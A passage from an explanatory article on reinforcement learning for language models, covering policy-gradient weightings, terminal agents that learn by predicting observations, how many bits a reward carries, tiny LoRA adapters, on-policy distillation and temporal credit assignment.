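| Plain policy gradient | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 99 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 9.95 | 99 |
| Delightful policy gradient | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Target policy optimization | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 4.5 |

The last column matters most when the optimiser fixes the overall size of each step, because then only the relative weights of the images affect the step.

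### The MNIST comparison

Osband tested the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small network classified images in batches of 100, and its only feedback was whether each guess was right. For the supervised comparison, an identical network trained on the correct labels. Over 10,000 updates, averaged across 100 runs, the delightful policy gradient closed roughly half the gap in error between plain policy gradient and supervised learning.

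The experiment also separated sampling noise from the pass-rate factor. Osband let the agent make up to 100 guesses per image, which removes most of the noise. Plain policy gradient's error fell, but only to the level it would reach with exact averages. The delightful version reached that level with a single guess per image. It used a baseline that needs no labels, which *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) defines as the sum of the squared probabilities, $\sum_a \pi(a)^2$. For a uniform policy over ten digits, this is 0.1.

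Kaddour repeated the MNIST task with 20 runs per method. The final error was 5.3 percent for plain policy gradient, 5.9 percent for GRPO with one guess per image, and 2.9 percent for target policy optimization. Target policy optimization reached 5 percent error after 1,600 updates, while the delightful policy gradient took 2,200. When Kaddour kept the standardised rewards but used them as plain multipliers again, the error rose to 7.2 percent.

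Davis and Recht are indifferent between the objectives when considering where training ends, if the policy can represent any solution and the optimiser finds the best one. They allow that the path there may differ, and in these MNIST results, with a fixed number of updates, the path made a clear difference. But the best weighting seems to depend on the task. Kaddour also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to reverse a string of tokens, and rewarded it only if the whole string was right. On eight-token strings, with the same number of prompts, the delightful policy gradient got 58.8 percent wrong, GRPO 27.6 percent and target policy optimization 8.6 percent.

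### Observations as a second source

The reward is the only feedback on how good an action was, but an agent can also learn to predict what will happen next, because the observation that follows each action shows the correct answer. Sutton (1988) noted that a learner can take training examples for prediction directly from ordinary sensory input, without a teacher. In the terms used above, an observation is instructive feedback on a prediction, because the robot finds out what is behind the door whether it predicted a corridor or a cupboard.

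Barto and Dietterich describe using each transition as a supervised training example for a model of the environment, with the state and action as the input and the next state as the label. Once the model is good enough, the agent can compute a policy from it or practise inside it. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, an early design of this kind that runs the same learning process alternately on the real world and on a learned model of it.

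Suppose the robot wanders through the building for 500 steps and never reaches the goal. Every reward is 0, so REINFORCE without a baseline leaves the policy unchanged. But the robot can still build a partial map from the 500 transitions. Once it finds the goal, it can plan a route there from any place on the map, including places it has never started from to reach the goal.

Barto and Dietterich wrote that methods that learn a model of the environment typically need the fewest trials but don't scale well to very large problems. Larger networks have since weakened the objection about scale. Danijar Hafner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single algorithm could master diverse control tasks by practising inside a learned world model.

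Language-model agents that work in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, receive a great many observations. The terminal answers each command with file listings, error messages or test results. Standard training uses these only as context for the next command. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added a second term to the GRPO loss, which trains the model to predict the terminal's output:

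$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05.$$

The extra term adds little computation, because the model already computes the necessary probabilities while processing the text. It also lets the model learn from failed attempts. In the runs with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the success rate was often below 15 percent.

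The researchers trained the models on 8,770 terminal tasks, giving a reward of 1 if the final tests passed, and then evaluated them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 harder tasks. Qwen3-8B passed 2.70 percent of attempts after GRPO alone and 5.17 percent with prediction added. The 14-billion-parameter version passed 5.17 percent after GRPO alone and 10.79 percent with prediction. The successes were few, with the smaller model's rates representing 12 and 23 out of 445 attempts. On 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks, the smaller model's pass rate rose from 54.9 to 63.7 percent.

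The models had also learned something about terminals in general. When Shrivastava and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on sessions recorded by a stronger model, its average error in predicting the terminal's output (cross-entropy per token) had fallen from 0.29 to 0.07 on familiar kinds of task, while training with GRPO alone barely changed it.

The benefit on Terminal-Bench was much smaller for a model that had first learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations. Its score went from 7.64 to 7.87 percent. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They trained models on 50,000 demonstrations and then ran reinforcement learning with and without the ECHO term. The pass rate rose from 5.6 to 5.9 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and fell from 12.3 to 9.6 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one.

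Zhang and colleagues got better results by training the model to predict observations during the demonstration stage and then using ordinary GRPO. The smaller model's pass rate rose from 5.6 to 7.2 percent. The larger model's success rate on a single attempt fell from 12.3 to 11.0 percent, but its chance of solving a task at least once in 16 attempts rose from 23.6 to 27.0 percent.

### Learning without any reward

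*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) proposes training agents on the consequences of their own actions where no reliable reward exists. Shrivastava and colleagues tested a similar idea by switching off the reward for their best 8-billion-parameter model and training it for up to 100 more steps only to predict terminal output. At the best point in each run, its pass rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on tasks like the original ones, 10.0 points on Python scripting tasks and 5.2 points on another unfamiliar set, but fell by 3.9 points on a fourth set. The researchers suspect that the terminal's output in that fourth set had less to do with the choices that mattered.

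Reward still contributed to these gains. The model had already trained with reward for 500 steps, so it had learned to pursue the task in the prompt. On the three unfamiliar sets, the researchers also discarded attempts with malformed commands, which is itself a simple judgement of how good the actions were.

Observations alone cannot show an agent which outcome to aim for. For example, a robot might be placed in two buildings with the same layout, where the goal is in the kitchen of one and the office of the other, and nothing it can see marks the spot. If it learns only from its observations, it will build the same map in both buildings and have no reason to behave differently, although the best policies differ. A language model can do better because its prompt describes the goal in words, but it still needs earlier training that makes it act on the description.

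Training an agent to predict can lead it away from its task. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the weight $\lambda$ on the prediction loss from 0.05 to 0.2, some runs collapsed into behaviour whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful. An agent that keeps listing the same empty folder can predict the result almost perfectly, and the prediction loss does not penalize the repetition.

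## How much information a reward carries

A terminal session can return hundreds of lines of text, while the reward at its end is a single 1 or 0. Information theory measures this difference in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In 2025, several researchers used this measure to argue that reinforcement learning gives a language model thousands or even a million times less information to learn from, per unit of computing, than ordinary training on text. The arithmetic is sound for a right-or-wrong reward at the end of a long answer. Its practical meaning is less clear, because some language models have improved a great deal after updates that could hold only about two hundred bits.

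### Labels and rewards in bits

When an event with probability $p$ happens, it conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits, so rarer events convey more. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely answers. A label that names the correct one conveys $-\log_2 0.001 \approx 9.97$ bits. A learner that guesses, and finds out only whether it was right, gets the same 9.97 bits if it was, but that happens once in 1,000 guesses. The other 999 times it has eliminated a single answer and gained about 0.0014 bits. The average is the binary entropy of the pass rate,

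$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is about 0.011 bits here.

| Pass rate | Bits in a label | Average bits in a right-or-wrong reward | Label ÷ reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.469 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0114 | 870 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |

On average, a label carries at least as much information as the reward, because anyone who has the label can work out the reward. The formulas appear to show the opposite above a pass rate of 0.5. At 0.9, they give 0.47 bits for the reward and 0.15 for the label. But the 0.15 figure applies only when the expected answer is correct. One time in ten a different answer is correct, and the label then conveys at least 3.32 bits, which brings its average to at least 0.47.

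*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 training runs on a task of this kind, memorising a number between 1 and $N$. A learner that was given the number needed about as many episodes for a large $N$ as for a small one, but with a right-or-wrong reward, the episodes needed grew in proportion to $N$.

A reply with only two values can still be informative. If the reply were "too high" or "too low", a learner could find one number in 1,000 in about ten guesses by always guessing the middle of the remaining range, because the two replies would be about equally likely each time. How much an agent learns therefore depends on what it tries. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats the design of an efficient agent as a question of what information to seek, how to seek it and what to retain.

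A learner that starts from nothing spends much of its training at the bottom of the table. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, more than four-fifths of the computing needed to go from 0.00001 to 0.5 is spent below a pass rate of 0.1. An untrained model that had to guess the next word from a vocabulary of 100,000, with only right or wrong as feedback, would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95 percent chance of being right at least once. Training on text lifts the pass rate above this range before reinforcement learning begins. In a game, an opponent of equal strength has a similar effect because it keeps the learner's chance of winning near one half.

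### From the reward to the weights

An article by John Schulman, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, set off the debate in September 2025. Thinking Machines Lab is an AI company that provides tools for fine-tuning language models. The argument starts from the policy-gradient update, which multiplies a direction by an advantage:

$$G = S \times A, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(\tau).$$

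The direction $S$ depends on the model's own answer $\tau$, so the model could compute it before the reward arrived. Only the advantage $A$ depends on the unknown rule $R$ by which the environment gives rewards. According to a theorem known as the data-processing inequality, processing a message cannot add information about its source. With the model and its training history taken as given,

$$I(G; R) \le I(A; R \mid S) \le H(A),$$

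where $I(G;R)$ is the information the update carries about the reward rule. If the advantage can take $B$ distinguishable values, the limit is $\log_2 B$ bits. For a single right-or-wrong reward it is one bit, whatever the length of the answer or the size of the model.

*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that proves several such limits, argues that they hold even though the update contains a separate number for each of billions of weights. Multiplying a long vector by one number doesn't add new information about the task to the vector.

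Several attempts at the same question may also reveal overlapping information. If exactly one final answer is right, *sft v rl* shows that $K$ attempts convey at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits, because either one of the $K$ answers is right or none is. Thirty-two attempts therefore convey at most 5.04 bits, not 32. For eight different guesses among 1,000 equally likely answers, the actual figure is only 0.09 bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser limit of $K \times H(p)$, which allows up to one bit per attempt. This limit is appropriate when the result of one attempt doesn't determine the results of the others, as with programs that may each pass or fail a set of tests.

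An algorithm cannot avoid the limit by dividing one outcome among many steps. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) summarises a related analysis by Yingru Li. With one advantage for the whole episode, the limit is $\log_2 B$ bits, where $B$ now stands for the batch size. With a separate advantage for each step, the limit can rise to the entropy of the whole reward sequence. If that sequence is all zeros until a final 1 or 0, its entropy is still at most one bit.

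### Estimates for language models

Schulman applied the limit to a training run on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give 320,000 attempts, which carry at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million bits. Both figures assume a full bit per attempt. At a pass rate of 0.1, the MATH figure falls to about 150,000 bits, and the limit for groups with a single right answer lowers it to about 50,000.

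Schulman estimates that the typical loss in supervised training is around one bit per token, so an answer of several thousand tokens would provide several thousand bits. He notes that a model needs this much information to memorise the text, but less to do well on new text.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compared how much information reinforcement learning and training on text provide per unit of computing. He counted the bits available for each token that a model produces and learns from. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits if the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 if it also uses the context well. Ord takes 3 bits as typical for most of training on text.

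For reinforcement learning, Ord assumed at least 10,000 tokens per attempt, because DeepSeek's reasoning models used about 12,000 and later 23,000 on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guessed a million. One bit per attempt is then 0.0001 or 0.000001 bits per token. By these estimates, training on text provides about 30,000 or 3 million times as much information per token. Ord gives the overall range as 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

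He checks the figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, which he estimates has about a trillion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. At roughly 30 bits per parameter, that is 3 bits of storage per token. But parameters may hold much less. Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Schulman cites, found that networks store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would have stored only 0.2 bits per token, which would make Ord's gap 15 times smaller but still very large.

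Ord also points out that a right-or-wrong reward again carries little information when the model nearly always succeeds. At a pass rate of 0.99, the reward for each attempt carries 0.08 bits on average. This could slow training for work where users need a model to succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

### Training with small adapters

If a reward delivers so few bits, a model shouldn't have to change billions of weights to absorb them. Researchers have tested this prediction with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For each weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

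$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale, $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. The rank is the width of $B$, which equals the height of $A$. At rank 1, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million trainable parameters.

Thinking Machines Lab trained this model by reinforcement learning on MATH and on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. With the best learning rate for each method, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, within the noise of the runs. The lab repeated the comparison with Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems. Adapters of several ranks again learned almost as fast as full training, and the models' answers grew longer in the same way. In supervised training, by contrast, small adapters fell behind once the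 dataset exceeded their capacity. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026), in *Tina*, also used adapters to train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and found it competitive with leading models trained by reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues made the adapter far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds a combination of fixed random matrices and trains only the numbers that set the proportions:

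$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original matrix, the $P_i$ are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the $v_i$. Many layers can share the same $v_i$, so the number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent with 13 trained parameters, and to 95 percent with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120.

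The 13 parameters occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem in each pass, which produced 90,000 rewards. The trained model can differ from the original by no more than 208 bits, so it kept at most about 2.3 bits per thousand rewards. The ceiling of one bit per reward probably did not limit its progress on GSM8K.

Morris and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training to what each method requires the model to store. A written solution contains the reasoning that matters, but also its author's choice of words and layout, and the supervised loss penalises the model for failing to reproduce any of this. In reinforcement learning, wording unrelated to success appears in both right and wrong answers, so its effects tend to cancel over many attempts. The comparison doesn't fully isolate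 this cause, because the written solutions came from outside the model. The researchers acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own answers.

### How much of the gain is answer format

The same paper also gives a starting score higher than 76 percent. One of its tables lists the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a score taken from earlier work by Zeng and colleagues, who used a different set-up. In that table, the model scores 91.8 percent with 13 trained parameters and 91.7 percent after full training, both on a harder set of problems. The gain from 13 parameters is 3.6 points when measured from 88.2 percent, compared with 15 points when measured from 76 percent.

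The two starting scores differ by 12 points even though both come from the same model before any further training. The difference must come from the evaluation, for example from the prompt, the sampling method or the way the checker finds the final answer. Up to four-fifths of the 15-point gain could therefore come from the model learning to present its answers as the test requires. Scoring the trained and untrained models under both set-ups would give a better estimate.

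Format explains less of the gain on the harder tests in the table. Training 13 parameters raises the score from 64.6 to 74.6 percent on 500 MATH problems and from 30.0 to 54.5 percent on AMC23, another set of contest problems. The average over six tests rises from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two-thirds of the gain from full training. Some of this gain may still come from differences in evaluation, because Morris and colleagues again took the untrained scores from Zeng and colleagues. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and that training changed only its style, for example by making its answers longer.

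The result also depends heavily on the model. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same score, and suggested that Qwen's initial training data may have included similar problems. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) extends the test to more model families. On Qwen2.5-7B, training a few parameters achieved much of a larger adapter's gain in average accuracy over four sampled answers. But when the model always chose its most probable token, its accuracy was higher before training, which left less room for improvement. This suggests that training partly made the model more consistent in giving answers that were already likely.

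TinyLoRA changed accuracy little on models from other families. These models could still improve, since a rank-32 adapter raised the GSM8K score by 18.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.4 points for Mistral-7B, again measured by taking the most probable token at each step. *How Low Can You Go* argues that the few random directions available to TinyLoRA didn't include a useful one for these models. Thirteen parameters are therefore enough for some models on some mathematics, but there is little reason to treat that number as the size of the skill.

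### Whether adapter size measures bits

Small adapters might work for reasons unrelated to the number of bits in the reward. If information determines the necessary rank, a reward for every token should require a larger adapter than a reward for the whole answer. Gernitis tested this in a Stanford course report, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with three kinds of reward: one for the final answer, one for each reasoning step, and one for each token, given by a teacher model. Each kind of reward had 18 runs, which covered adapters from rank 1 to rank 256 and full training.

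Rank 1 did about as well as full training with all three kinds of reward. With outcome rewards, rank 1 reached 55.0 percent accuracy and full training reached 55.3 percent. With a reward for every token, rank 1 reached 42.7 percent and full training 42.0 percent. With a reward for each step, the two also reached similar accuracy, but all of these runs then collapsed because of how the rewards added up over the steps.

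Gernitis used only 100 test problems, so differences below about 5 points could be noise. Each run had only 1,600 attempts, so even the densest reward may not have supplied enough information to fill the smallest adapter. Still, rank 1 succeeded in all three cases, so its success with outcome rewards is weak evidence for the one-bit argument.

*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why low rank might help. For a simplified one-layer network, it proves a rank-dependent limit on how far training can move the policy from its starting point. A low-rank adapter may therefore keep training stable by preventing large changes to the policy.

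Another possibility is that reinforcement learning changes these models very little, however many bits it receives. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this view with an experiment in which an adapter learned to copy the output probabilities of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The adapter had only 0.27 to 0.49 percent as many parameters as the base model and learned from only 100 randomly chosen problems, yet it reproduced the RL-trained model's accuracy on MATH and GSM8K in all four pairs of models.

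### Where the one-bit limit stops

The one-bit limit comes from the choice to give each episode a single right-or-wrong reward. A graded reward with 16 distinguishable levels could convey up to 4 bits. If each of an answer's $T$ tokens receives its own right-or-wrong score, *sft v rl* gives a limit of $T$ bits, which an agent can reach when the scores are independent and each is equally likely to be right or wrong. Ord observes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

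Training on correct answers is more efficient when someone else supplies them. If a random attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, an expert's correct solution conveys about 10 bits in the simple model of *sft v rl*. A model that has to find the solution itself needs 1,000 attempts on average, so it gets only about 0.01 bits per attempt. The same limit applies when a checker filters the model's own answers and the model trains on the correct ones, even though the training step looks supervised.

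Observations also weaken the limit, because its derivation assumes that the episode contains no information about the reward rule until the reward arrives. This assumption is reasonable for a mathematics problem that the model solves without help, but it fails for a coding agent that runs a test and reads "expected 12, got 11", because the message reveals part of what the checker will accept.

Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal experiments add a loss for predicting the terminal's messages, so each token of a message serves as a label. If a test log has 1,000 tokens and the model is uncertain enough to gain a tenth of a bit from each, the log conveys 100 bits, compared with at most one from the final result. Schulman also exempts methods that learn to predict observations from his figure of one bit per episode, which he says may apply only to policy gradients.

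Written criticism is another source of information. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes a method that gives the learner written critiques of earlier failures as well as a scalar reward. Training converged in fewer than half as many steps. The paper attributes this to the extra information in the critiques, but it assumes the size of that contribution rather than measuring it in bits.

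### Whether fewer bits mean less learning

Both figures in Ord's estimate are upper limits, so a model does not necessarily learn more from the method with the higher limit. Ord also notes that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little use.

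Training on text teaches a model to predict every word, and success at a particular task is at most a by-product. An outcome reward measures that success directly. A few bits about task success may therefore change a model's behaviour more than thousands of bits about everything else. This could happen, for example, because irrelevant wording cancels out, as Morris and colleagues describe.

How much a model can learn from a few bits of reward depends on what it can already do. Suppose it can work through a problem step by step but usually answers immediately. A few bits are enough to favour working step by step, and accuracy may jump. Now suppose the task is to give a stranger's ten-digit telephone number, which appears nowhere in the model's training text. The number contains about 33 bits. A single written example would supply all of them, whereas a reward given only for the complete number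 would require the model to guess among 10 billion possibilities.

The same reasoning helps explain why agents that learned video games from nothing needed so much practice. They had to learn everything from the reward, including how to interpret the screen. A language model has already learned most of what it needs from its training on text.

Ord explains the success of reinforcement learning in 2025 by arguing that it produces depth rather than breadth. He recalls that DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at particular Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another, and that its Go program couldn't have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. He expects language models to improve greatly on the tasks their developers choose and to gain fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. The adapter experiments can't confirm or refute this because they covered only mathematics.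 Testing the hypothesis would require comparing gains on many unrelated skills, with equal computing for both kinds of training.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation keeps the model's own attempts but replaces the single reward with a score for every token. The student, which is the model in training, writes an answer as it would in reinforcement learning. A stronger model, the teacher, then reads the answer and computes how probable it finds each token. The advantage of token $a_t$, given the text $s_t$ before it, is

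$$A_t = \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$ and the token becomes less probable. If the student gives it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is about +1.1. Averaged over the student's answers, the advantage is zero when the two models agree completely and negative otherwise.

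In ordinary distillation, the student learns from answers the teacher wrote. It is never trained to recover from its own mistakes, so it has the same weakness as the robot that learned only from demonstrations. On-policy distillation trains the student in the situations its own outputs lead to.

*On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu, Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) gives an example in which a student model is asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because they melt, but the student treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher model's scores penalise the tokens that begin the misguided steps, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from those steps. An outcome reward would have penalised every token equally.

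To measure how much faster distillation was, the company first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to reach its final level, and distillation reached it in fewer than ten. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less computing, partly because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

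This comparison measures how fast a model can copy a good policy that reinforcement learning first had to find. Lu likewise argues that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for strategies, and that distillation is a shortcut to learning them once they have been found.

Where a good teacher already exists, on-policy distillation can save compute over reinforcement learning. In figures from the Qwen team, a model that started at 55.0 percent on the 2024 AIME problems reached 67.6 percent after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, but 74.4 percent after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines Lab went from 60 to 70 percent in about 150 steps. It estimated that supervised training would have needed 9 to 30 times as much compute, extrapolating from 400,000 examples to 2 million. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large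 Language Models* (2026) counts this experiment as independent confirmation of the Qwen result.

Even so, distillation needed only seven to ten times fewer steps. If an answer of several thousand tokens supplied several thousand independent bits, distillation should have needed thousands of times fewer. In another run, the student came close to the teacher's accuracy on AIME after 5,120 attempts at a single problem. Much of what the teacher conveys must therefore be the same from one problem to the next.

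Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) measured this redundancy in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on only the first part of each of 64 fixed answers to one mathematics problem, varying its length from 128 to 7,168 tokens. Going beyond the first 1,024 tokens improved accuracy on contest problems only marginally.

The later tokens were useful on their own. Yao and colleagues divided the first 4,096 tokens of the longer answers into four equal blocks and trained on one block at a time. Training on any block closed about 92 percent of the gap between student and teacher on that block, and between 46.5 and 70.4 percent of the gap on the other three. Most of what the student could learn from one block was therefore available from the others, so counting tokens overstates the amount of supervision.

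Yao and colleagues used this finding to reduce the compute needed for training. Their method picks a random length limit for each batch, usually a short one, so the student trains on the later parts of answers only occasionally. In tests on full training sets, it gave slightly higher accuracy in mathematics with about 45 percent of the usual compute per update. In programming, it remained competitive with about 60 percent of the compute.

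More supervision can also lead to a worse result if it trains the model toward the wrong target. In Gernitis's experiment, the student started at 37.5 percent and averaged about 52 percent after training with outcome rewards, but only 43 percent after distillation. The teacher was much better at math than the student, but its answers averaged about 3,200 tokens and the student had a limit of 1,536. The per-token scores trained the student toward long answers that it could not finish within its limit.

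## Working out which action earned the reward

On-policy distillation needs a stronger model to score each token. A learner without such a teacher has to work out from the reward which of its actions mattered. Minsky described this problem in 1961, and it is now usually called temporal credit assignment because the actions that may have earned the reward happen at different times. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning from a finite amount of experience how much an action influences an outcome.

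### Credit over time, credit within a network, and rare rewards

Structural credit assignment asks which weights in a network were responsible for an output. Both this problem and that of working out which action earned the reward appear in the policy-gradient update for a single action, $A_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The gradient gives the change in each weight that makes the action more probable, and backpropagation computes it exactly. The advantage $A_t$ determines whether the action should become more probable, but the agent can only estimate it, so it can reinforce the wrong action even when every gradient is correct.

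Sparse reward is another difficulty, separate from credit assignment. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons 20 times and gets a reward of 1 only if all 20 choices are right. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in a million episodes, but a success leaves nothing to work out, because every choice had to be right. If only the first choice matters, the agent succeeds in half its episodes, and the hard part is finding out which of the 20 choices made the difference. Pignatelli and colleagues make a similar distinction. Once the data contain enough successful episodes, they consider a failure to learn from them a failure of credit assignment. They say it is an open question how many successes are enough.

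They describe a task's difficulty by its depth, density and breadth. Depth is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. In their main example, an agent must pick up a key, open a door with it, and reach a reward behind the door. Picking up the key is useful only if the agent then opens the door, so the credit for picking it up depends on the agent's later policy. In other tasks, the outcome is delayed but later actions don't affect it.

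Density concerns how much the actions influence the outcome. The survey calls a task $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Z \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(Z \mid s)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $Z$ is the return and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much knowing the action changes the prediction of the return. When only the first of 20 buttons matters, that choice provides one bit and the others none, for an average of 0.05 bits per choice. Density is also low when the environment is so random that actions hardly affect what happens.

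Breadth is the number of different routes to the same outcome. If two corridors both lead to the goal, neither turn should get more credit. Breadth rarely prevents success, but Pignatelli and colleagues point out that common algorithms stop exploring after they find a few good routes. If the usual corridor then closes, the agent has no reliable estimate for the other one.

### A reward that depends on the first of T choices

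The button task shows how irrelevant actions add noise. Let the agent make $T$ choices, each with its own weight and each equally likely to be button A or button B. The reward is 1 if the first choice was A and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of one half, REINFORCE changes the weight for choice $t$ in proportion to

$$g_t = \big(R - \tfrac12\big)\big(a_t - \tfrac12\big),$$

where $a_t$ is 1 for A and 0 for B. For the first choice, the two factors are either both $+\tfrac12$ or both $-\tfrac12$, so $g_1$ is always 1/4. For every other choice the signs are unrelated, and $g_t$ is $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$ with equal probability. Its average is zero and its variance is 1/16, so the $T-1$ irrelevant choices add a total variance of $(T-1)/16$.

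Averaging over $N$ episodes divides this variance by $N$. The noise is then as large as the useful part of the update when

$$\frac{T-1}{16N} = \Big(\frac14\Big)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = T-1.$$

With 101 choices, the noise in one episode has a typical length of 2.5, ten times that of the useful part. The agent needs 100 episodes to reduce the noise to 0.25.

Each choice here has its own weight, so the noise does not affect the first choice. In a neural network, however, the choices share weights. In the extreme case, where one weight controls all 101 choices, the update is the sum of the components, and about 46 percent of single-episode updates make button A less probable.

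The effect of length therefore depends on how the policy is built. *From Reasoning to Agentic* states in one passage that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but in another that no universal rule links length to variance. The button task supports the second claim because the total noise grows with $T$ while the noise in each separate weight stays at 1/16.

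### Discounting and complete returns

The oldest methods assume that an action taken shortly before a reward probably contributed more to it than an earlier one. Discounting builds this assumption into the return. In the button task with 100 choices, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the return after the first choice almost to zero, while the return after the last can still be 1. In this task, discounting therefore removes almost all of the useful part of the update but keeps much of the noise.

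Discounting works better when rewards arrive throughout an episode. If each of 100 rewards has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the undiscounted return has a variance of $100\sigma^2$, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces this to about $5.3\sigma^2$. But if the designer cares about total reward, discounting also biases learning against actions with late effects.

The Monte Carlo method uses the complete return from each state as the target for that state's value:

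$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(S_t)\,].$$

For a fixed policy, the target $G_t$ is unbiased, because a state's value is by definition the average return that follows it. Its variance can be large, since $G_t$ includes the effects of chance in every later step. The agent must also store the episode and wait for it to end.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, is the general name for the bootstrapped updates that SARSA and Q-learning make to action values. Applied to state values, it moves each estimate by a fraction of the TD error, the difference between the target and the old estimate:

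$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t), \qquad V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t.$$

TD errors solve the button task once the agent has learned accurate values. The value starts at one half, becomes 1 or 0 after the first choice, and then stays there. The TD error is therefore $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ at the first choice and zero at all the others, so using TD errors as advantages removes the noise completely.

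Bootstrapping reduces variance by using the agent's existing estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the robot has entered a corridor 100 times and reached the goal from there 90 times. It now enters the corridor through a new door and fails. Averaging complete returns would give the door a value of 0, while using the corridor's estimate would give it about 0.9. Sutton and Barto attribute the speed of bootstrapping to this ability to recognise a state on returning to it. But when the agent mistakes one state for another, it copies the wrong value, which biases the estimate.

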